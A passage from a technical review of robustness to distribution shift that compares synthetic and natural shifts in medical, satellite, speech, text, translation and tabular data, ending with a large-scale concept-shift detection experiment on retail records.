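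Cui and colleagues also tested models that outline organs and tumours, and found that 9 of the 15 most harmful alterations were specific to medicine. They conclude that standard benchmarks may underestimate the risk. This is plausible, but the count is weak evidence for it, because medical alterations make up a smaller share of the worst 15 (60%) than of the full list (70%). However, the outlining tests used 19 alterations, which may have been a different mix. The average losses were also similar. With full fine-tuning, the overlap between MedSAM's outlines and the correct ones fell by 2.1 points under general alterations and 2.6 under medical ones, averaged over five datasets.

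### Satellite images and scientific figures

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested shift detectors on real differences between collections of aerial images. They trained three networks on RESISC45 and tested them on two other collections, using only the classes the collections share. On UC Merced, the harder of the two, accuracy fell from 98% to 84% for a ResNet-18 and from 99% to 91% for a vision transformer.

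They then compared the networks' internal features on old and new images, in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. Detection generally improved with larger windows, as it had for photographs. The Cramér–von Mises test did well even with 16 images. It resembles the KS test but adds up the gaps between the two curves instead of taking only the largest. But the reported rates count only shifted windows, so a test that often raises false alarms would also score well.

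Judging images one at a time worked much worse. Six such methods had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 with the ResNet-18. When set to catch 95% of the shifted images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones.

The study therefore supports carrying over two findings about detection, that larger samples help and that single images are hard to judge. It doesn't test noise, rotation or attacks, so it can't show whether those resemble the differences between aerial collections. That needs a direct comparison, as with photographs, where synthetic shifts predicted natural ones only weakly.

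*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about scientific figures in chemistry and mathematics. It rotated the figures by 5 to 20 degrees, blurred them, lowered their contrast or cropped them. The table gives accuracy for some of the models on an easier set of chemistry questions, averaged over all the alterations.

| Model | Clean | Altered |
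|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% |

A slightly crooked figure is realistic enough, since people photograph worksheets by hand. The small losses for the three best models fit the modest effect of mild rotation on vision-language models' answers about photographs. But the averages don't separate rotation from the other changes, and the clean percentages are consistent with a test of only 94 questions, in which case a 3-point drop would be about three questions.

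Some of the scores also look odd. LLaVA's accuracy is identical to two decimal places with and without alterations, which could mean that it makes little use of the pictures. On a harder chemistry set, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% with whole figures but 13.6% when large parts were missing. Rehman and Shafique argue against a software error because repeated runs gave the same 0%. But the runs used the same prompts and answer-reading program, so a fault in either would also recur in every run.

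### Noise and attacks on speech

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that trace the sound wave. Gaussian noise added to these numbers sounds like a steady hiss. Researchers usually give its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(power of the recording / power of the noise).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the recording has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB they are equal. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about sound, goes down to −20 dB, where the noise has 100 times the power of the recording. At that level the noise hides the sound, as it can hide a digit in an image, and a correct answer is so unlikely that the paper treats refusing to answer as the desired response.

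The same ratio can serve as a perturbation budget. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses a limit of 30 dB, which keeps the change to about 3% of the recording's amplitude. Listeners can still notice a change within this limit, because noise that a loud vowel would hide may be audible in a pause. The paper therefore adds an attack that accounts for human hearing.

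In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested speech recognizers under 114 conditions, including white Gaussian noise and PGD attacks. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The table gives the clean error rate and how much it rises under three shifts. The noise and gathering columns are adjusted for how badly each condition reduces sound quality, but the attack column is not, so only comparisons within a column are reliable.

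| Recognizer | Clean error rate | White noise | Attack on each recording | Distant microphone at gatherings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 1.6 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 2.7 | 61.7 | 45.7 |
| Whisper large | 8.0 | 2.9 | 53.6 | 40.9 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4 | 16.2 | 36.8 | 69.5 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 26.0 | 31.1 | 77.3 |

For these five recognizers, the order under attack is exactly the reverse of the order under noise. Across all nine English systems in the main results, the rank correlation between the two is −0.6. The Spanish results look similar, with Whisper large doing best in noise and a small Wav2Vec model doing best under attack. So the finding that robustness to noise doesn't bring robustness to attacks holds even more strongly for speech.

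The reason for the reversal is less clear. Shah and colleagues point to CTC, a training method used in Wav2Vec models, and found that CTC systems resisted attacks better overall. But a CTC version of Parakeet did very badly under attack, with an increase of 71.2. The attack may also have been weaker against some systems than others. The reversal disappeared when the attacker had to use the same sound for every recording, and Wav2Vec 2.0 large then did worst of the nine.

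White noise was a better guide to real conditions than to attacks. Across the nine systems, the last column, which uses recordings of dinner parties and meetings, has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the noise column and about 0.4 with the clean error rate. Nine systems from a few families are too few to establish this firmly. The noise scores also don't show how severe the problem is, since white noise hardly affected Parakeet, which did badly on the recordings of gatherings.

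Gaussian noise is easy to define for sound, but its realism is limited because a steady hiss does not imitate the echoes and other voices in real rooms. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that Gaussian noise at 10 dB hardly affected speech recognizers' overall error rates, while strong reverberation raised them for some.

### Why text has no pixel noise

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each an identification number. Tokens with nearby numbers need not be related, so adding a little noise to the numbers would replace words with unrelated ones. A program could instead add noise to the model's internal representation of each token, but the result wouldn't match any text that a person could type.

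Researchers therefore change the text itself. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) replaces each character, with probability p, with a random character or, in another version, with one from a neighbouring key on the keyboard. It also replaces words with synonyms. Changing p affects the number of changes but not their size, because a letter either changes or stays the same, whereas a pixel can change by 1 level or by 100.

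Adversarial changes are hard to define for text because an edit can be small by one measure and large by another. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering text, can insert characters that are invisible to a reader but give the model extra tokens. Deleting the word "not" removes only three letters but reverses the meaning. Limiting the number of edits therefore doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, so someone has to check the meaning separately.

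### Spelling errors in translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared artificial spelling errors with ones people had made. They tested systems that translate French, German and Czech talks into English. The artificial errors included hitting a neighbouring key once in each word and shuffling all of a word's letters. The natural errors came from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, and replaced about 40% to 50% of the words in the test texts.

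The table shows BLEU scores for one French system after different kinds of training. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100.

| Training text | Clean | Random order | Wrong keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Random order | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Wrong keys | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
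| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of artificial error didn't help with the other kind or with natural errors. This matches the finding from photographs that robustness carries over mainly between similar alterations. It also suggests that the artificial errors weren't realistic. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural German errors and found that 34% came from how words sound and 32% were missing letters. Their artificial errors included neither kind.

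The advantage of training on natural errors is probably somewhat overstated, because the training and test errors came from the same list and a system could learn some of the exact misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk call their training method adversarial, but nobody computed the errors to fool a particular system, so they are closer to noise by the definitions used here.

Training on a better mixture of artificial errors does help. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) combined four kinds, including inserted letters, and regained 20% of the BLEU lost to natural errors in Czech and 50% in German. When the German test contained the most natural errors, BLEU rose from 12.5 to 23.3. Scores did not clearly improve on MTNT, a test built from informal online comments, where slang and missing punctuation may matter more than spelling.

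Newer translation systems cope much better without any such training. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) added errors to between 10% and 100% of the words and fitted a line to the loss of quality. The table shows their English-to-French results, measured with COMET, an automatic quality score. The last two columns give the estimated loss if every word contained an error.

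| System | Clean score | Two letters swapped | One wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −8.2 |

The clean scores differ by about a point, so general ability can't easily explain gaps of more than 60 points. Model size doesn't fully explain them either, because the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M degraded nearly as much as the much smaller OPUS, while an NLLB model of similar size did far better. Large web collections contain plenty of misspelled text, so exposure during training may help, as it may for noisy photographs, but this experiment doesn't test that.

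Peters and Martins also found that systems more robust to artificial errors translated social media text better. This is some evidence that the artificial errors resemble real ones, but they compared too few systems to separate the effect of robustness from the effects of other improvements.

### Typing errors and current language models

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that typing errors still lower a model's accuracy when it answers questions. They tested four question sets covering reading, common sense and school mathematics, with an error in 10% of the words. The table gives average accuracy.

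| Model | Clean | Wrong keys | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

Adding filler such as "um" or "you know" shifts the later words, somewhat as a translation shifts an image, but it had almost no effect. A typing error splits a familiar word into unusual tokens, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these fragments draw the model's attention away from the useful parts of the question. Across 4,160 examples, the degree of splitting was the best single predictor of whether a right answer became wrong.

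The experiment to rule out the effect of longer questions is less convincing. On 500 mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with harmless padding, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters, so swapping letters did less harm than the padding. In the main results, the same model at the same error rate scored only 51.8% and 42.0% with the two kinds of error.

The type of task also matters a lot. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that a typo rate of 10% hardly changed how well Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematics, their accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% at a rate of 70%. A reader can often guess a misspelled word from the words around it, but may not be able to work out a mistyped number from the rest of the question.

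The correct answers to some of the mathematics questions may also have changed. Zhu and colleagues report that failures mostly involve numbers in school mathematics, where swapping letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 56.9%. If the program also swapped digits, a price of 48 dollars could become 84, and a model that solved the altered question correctly would be marked wrong. Repeating the test with the digits unchanged would show how much of the loss comes from spelling.

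## Do the shifts carry over to tables of records?

Only Gaussian noise has a simple counterpart in tables of records, and it works only for numerical columns. Rotation has no meaning for a table, and an adversarial change has to keep values valid and alter only those a person could really change. Real differences between tables also often change the rule that links inputs to labels, which the image shifts are meant to preserve.

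### The three image shifts on a loan table

Suppose a bank uses a table like this to predict whether people will repay a loan:

| Customer number | Yearly income | Housing | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204,117 | 31,000 | Rents | Yes |
| 204,118 | 84,000 | Owns | Yes |
| 391,560 | 52,000 | Lives with family | No |

Noise with σ = 10 would be invisible in the income column but would ruin a column of ages. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *AdapTable*, therefore scaled the noise to each column:

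x′ = x + z·s, with z ~ N(0, 0.1²),

where s is the column's standard deviation in the training data. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, a typical change is about 2,000.

Scaling doesn't help with the housing column. If the bank's software stores the three options as 1, 2 and 3, noise might turn "owns" into 2.1, which matches none of them. A program can replace the option with another at random, but that change has no size, much like replacing a letter in text. Adding noise to a customer number produces either another customer's number or one that belongs to nobody. If the bank uses that number to look up past payments, the prediction may be based on another customer's record.

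Rotation doesn't carry over to tables because columns have no spatial order. Swapping the income and housing columns, along with their headings, doesn't change what the table records, whereas swapping two halves of a photograph changes the image. The nearest thing to a translation is a stray comma that pushes every later value in a row one column to the right, and a simple format check would catch that. Zoom has a closer counterpart, which is a change of units. Some laboratories report blood glucose in mg/dL and others in mmol/L, and the numbers differ by a factor of 18.

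FGSM and PGD use the slope of the loss to make adversarial changes, but many of the best classifiers for tables are sets of decision trees, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. If a tree splits on whether income is above 50,000, for example, its output is flat on both sides of that value. An attacker can still try different values and watch the output, but it is harder to decide which changes to allow. An applicant might overstate their income by a few thousand, but can't change their age or add a fourth housing category to a table that has three. The values also have to agree with one another, so a false date of birth needs a matching age.

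It also matters whether the new value is true. Reporting a false income doesn't change an applicant's chance of repaying, so the original label is still correct. An applicant who really earns more may become more likely to repay, in which case a different prediction could be correct.

### Corruptions made for tables

Kim and colleagues tested six corruptions:

- **Gaussian and uniform noise** change each value by about a tenth of the column's standard deviation or less.
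- **Random drop** gives each value a 20% chance of replacement by a random value from the same training column. It stands for missing data, though the classifier never receives a blank.
- **Column drop** does the same to whole columns, as if a data source had failed.
- **Numerical and categorical shift** leave every value alone but change which rows enter the test set, favouring rows with unusual values in the most important column.

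For numerical shift, the program fits a normal distribution to the column and picks rows for the test set with probability inversely proportional to their density under that distribution. A row two standard deviations from the mean is about 7 times as likely to be picked as a row at the mean, and a row three away is about 90 times as likely. Every chosen row is a real record, which is a big advantage over adding noise.

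*TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a prediction model for tables, also creates shifts by reweighting rows, and measures their strength by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities). A divergence of 0.1 moves two equally common classes to about 72% and 28%. This measure puts changes in labels and changes in inputs on one scale, whereas noise and rotation in images have no common scale.

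The next table gives Kim and colleagues' F1 scores for a simple neural network, averaged over the two classes. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the network finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

| Dataset | No corruption | Gaussian noise | Random drop | Column drop | Numerical shift | Categorical shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (loan repayment) | 38.2 | 33.1 | 31.4 | 32.3 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
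| Voting | 77.3 | 76.6 | 72.5 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 85.2 |
| Childhood lead | 47.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 48.8 |

The network looks perfectly robust on childhood lead only because it gives every child the same answer. It was nearly as bad on HELOC, so only the voting row is informative. There, noise lowered the score by less than a point and replaced values lowered it by nearly 5. The noise was also very mild. Pixel values in photographs typically have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the full range, so the same rule would give σ = 0.025 for images, less than a third of ImageNet-C's mildest setting.

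AdapTable adjusts a classifier's predictions to the estimated label frequencies of the new data. It raised the HELOC score by about 26 points without corruption and by about 25 with Gaussian noise. These gains are nearly the same, so the method was probably correcting a mismatch that existed before the noise was added.

### Real shifts in TableShift

That mismatch comes from TableShift, the source of all three datasets. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in which the training and test rows come from different groups. The table shows how much accuracy well-tuned boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) lost on some of these tasks.

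| What the classifier predicts | Difference between training and test rows | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 points |
| Repayment of a home credit line (HELOC) | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 points |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 14.5 points |
| Death in intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 points |
| High blood lead in children | Household poverty | 5.1 points |
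| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 points |
| Income above a threshold | Region | 1.3 points |

These are natural shifts, with no edited values. But Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant loss in performance, so we can't use the benchmark to estimate how often moving to a new group lowers performance.

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including several designed for robustness, and none of those consistently beat the ordinary ones. Accuracy on familiar rows and the change in label frequency together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on new rows. Almost any shift can alter label frequencies, so this result doesn't show that label shift is the main problem. In HELOC, for example, the training rows have a risk estimate above 63 and the test rows have 63 or below. People with poor credit repay less often, so the label frequencies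 change because the applicants differ. Borrowers who repay also look different in the two groups, so this isn't label shift in the strict sense. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term loosely and that real shifts almost always mix all three kinds.

### How often does the rule change?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tried to separate the kinds. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses census and traffic records from different states, cities and years. For each pair of places, they split the loss of accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different rule:

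1. Train a classifier on rows from the first place.
2. Reweight the rows from both places so that the inputs match, giving most weight to kinds of rows that are common in both.
3. Measure accuracy on the two reweighted sets. The inputs now match, so any remaining difference comes from the rule.
4. Attribute the rest of the loss to the inputs.

If an input x has frequency p(x) in one place and q(x) in the other, its share of each matched set is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). For example, if retired people make up 10% of one state and 30% of the other, they make up 16% of each matched set.

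The last column of the table shows how well accuracy in the first place predicts accuracy in the second, across thousands of trained models.

| Prediction and change of setting | Accuracy lost | Share due to the rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
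| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (resampled) | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

A changed rule was the main cause in five of the six natural settings. Liu and colleagues report the same for most of their 169 pairs of places or years, though they give the share as 80% in one passage and 87.2% in another. They also say that all 169 pairs lost more than 8 points, which can't be right, because 169 is the total number of pairs in the six settings and one of them, 2010 to 2017, lost only 6.4 points. The broad finding looks safe despite the doubt about the exact percentage.

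Their explanation is that the tables are missing columns. A photograph of a dog contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, while a row of census data leaves out much of what determines income. The California classifier did badly on educated professionals in Puerto Rico, so they added a census column for English proficiency, and the loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column didn't help with South Dakota, presumably because language isn't the issue there.

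The same change of setting can be mostly concept shift or mostly covariate shift, depending on which columns the bank or census bureau recorded. Without the English column, people with identical records earn different amounts in the two places, so the rule linking records to income has changed. With the column included, much of the difference comes from fewer people in Puerto Rico speaking English well, which is a change in the inputs.

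Within a single change of place, accuracy on familiar rows is a much less reliable way to choose a model than TableShift's results suggest. TableShift found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on familiar and new rows, which seems to conflict with the R² column. But that figure pools 15 tasks of very different difficulty, and an easy task tends to be easy on both sets of rows.

In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision with eight datasets and 172 pairs, Wang, Liu and colleagues again found that changed rules were the most common kind of shift. Methods designed to resist shifts did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model and its settings mattered more.

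### Newer models for tables

Tabular foundation models are networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table's labelled rows as input, they predict the remaining labels without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on the HELOC, voting and childhood lead datasets. They report that every model's AUC fell under shift, by 0.003 to 0.060, although their breakdown includes a few small improvements.

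These losses are much smaller than the 22.6 points of accuracy that boosted trees lost on HELOC, but both the models and the measures differ. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the rows, so a change in label frequency alone wouldn't affect it. On HELOC, the models probably still ranked applicants fairly well but used a cutoff that suited the old group and not the new one. That would also explain why AdapTable's correction helped so much.

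*Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models did best on small tables whose rows were split randomly into training and test sets. They did worse than boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on very large tables and when the test rows came from groups not seen in training, such as new hospitals.

Other recent work uses shifts that are hard to reproduce in images. *TabFSBench* (2025) covers columns that appear or disappear between training and testing. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on detecting harmful shifts, uses splits such as planned versus emergency hospital admissions, and economic records from before and after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

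### A changed rule in 137.5 million rows

After reproducing the image results, Pullu and colleagues applied their detectors to a table of about 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, the Turkish online shop where most of them work. The table feeds Trendyol's live recommendation system. Of its 158 ordinary numerical columns, 148 contained only zeros. The other ten held three identifiers, the size of each product collection, and six measures of how well the collection matches the item it was built around.

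The table had no usable outcomes, so the team created a label. Under the old rule, a row is positive if its image similarity is above zero, which makes 22% of rows positive. The new rule uses text similarity and makes 45% positive. The two rules disagree on 57% of rows. Partway through the table, the team began switching labels from the old rule to the new one without changing any inputs, so this is a concept shift.

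They tested a strong and a weak version of the change. In the strong version, 60% of rows were open to change, and each of these had a 75% chance of switching labels if the rules disagreed on it. The rules disagree on 57% of rows, so at full strength this version changes 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.57, or about 26%, of all labels. The weak version used 10% and 25%, which changes only 1.4%. Each version was introduced suddenly, along an S-shaped curve, along a straight ramp, or on and off, and they ran each of the eight resulting scenarios once.

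The detectors compared 50 successive positions in the table, each with about 2.75 million rows, with a fixed reference sample. Kernel MMD compares every pair of rows, so it had to work on samples of 3,000. A scalable version turns each row x into a list of 200 numbers, φ(x), made from random waves, and uses the approximation

MMD² ≈ ‖average φ(x) over old rows − average φ(x) over new rows‖².

The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of rows, not its square. The team also tried sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the rows onto random directions and measures how far the projected values would have to move to match the reference.

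| Test | Strong change detected | Weak change detected | Unchanged positions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each column | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KS on random combinations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kernel MMD | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Scalable MMD, calibrated threshold | 80.4% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

The methods in the first three rows are useless as alarms because they signal a shift almost everywhere. Yet the same kernel MMD program had matched the published image results to within 0.01 at 1,000 images.

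### Why good image detectors failed

The KS test on columns failed because of the identifiers. One of them has about 5.9 million different values, and the program took the first rows of each part of the table instead of a random sample. The identifiers therefore differed between the reference and every position, with a KS gap of about 0.20 whether or not the labels had changed. With these sample sizes and 11 columns (ten inputs and the label), a gap of about 0.02 triggers an alarm. The label column's gap was about 0.06, so the test might have worked without the identifiers, provided the other columns were stable. Pullu and colleagues deliberately kept the identifiers because real monitoring systems must handle such columns. They haven't yet tested whether random sampling would solve the problem.

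They suspect that kernel MMD raised false alarms because small samples made its similarity scale vary from position to position. A simpler explanation is that the rows really did differ, at least in their identifiers, and the test correctly detected this. The scalable version avoided the false alarms partly because its threshold came from positions known to be unchanged, so ordinary variation no longer triggered an alarm. It also used far more rows, which probably explains why its score tracked the strength of the change much better (a correlation of 0.94 in the strong scenarios). It took about 3 seconds per position, compared with 36 for kernel MMD.

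The 3.2% false-alarm rate is less informative than it looks. It amounts to one flagged position per scenario, almost certainly position 25 each time. Even before any labels were changed, the rows there had collections 19% larger than in the reference sample and similarity scores 11% to 13% lower, so the alarm correctly detected a natural shift. Position 25 also set the threshold, at roughly 50 times the average score of the other unchanged positions, and the reported rate includes the positions used to set the threshold.

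A lower threshold might not make the weak scenarios detectable, though. If a share w of the rows changes, MMD² grows with w². The weak change affects about 18 times fewer labels than the strong one, so its signal is more than 300 times smaller.

It is also unclear whether the successful tests detected a changed link between inputs and labels or only a higher share of positive labels. The strong change raises that share from 22% to about 32%, which could be detected by counting labels. Even the weak change raises it by about 0.6 points, more than four times the sampling error with a reference of 100,000 rows, although natural differences between positions can be nearly that large. Switching to a new rule with the same share of positives would be a better test of whether these methods detect a changed link.

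The experiment covers one company's table, with labels that nobody observed. It shows how detectors developed on images behave on a large table, but not whether noise, rotation or adversarial changes carry over, because the team altered no inputs.

It also depends on having labels. Pullu and colleagues suggest that a model's predictions could replace them, but a fixed model computes its predictions from the inputs alone, so they can't reveal a change in the rule either. To catch such a change, a shop has to wait for real outcomes, such as returned orders, or pay someone to label a sample.
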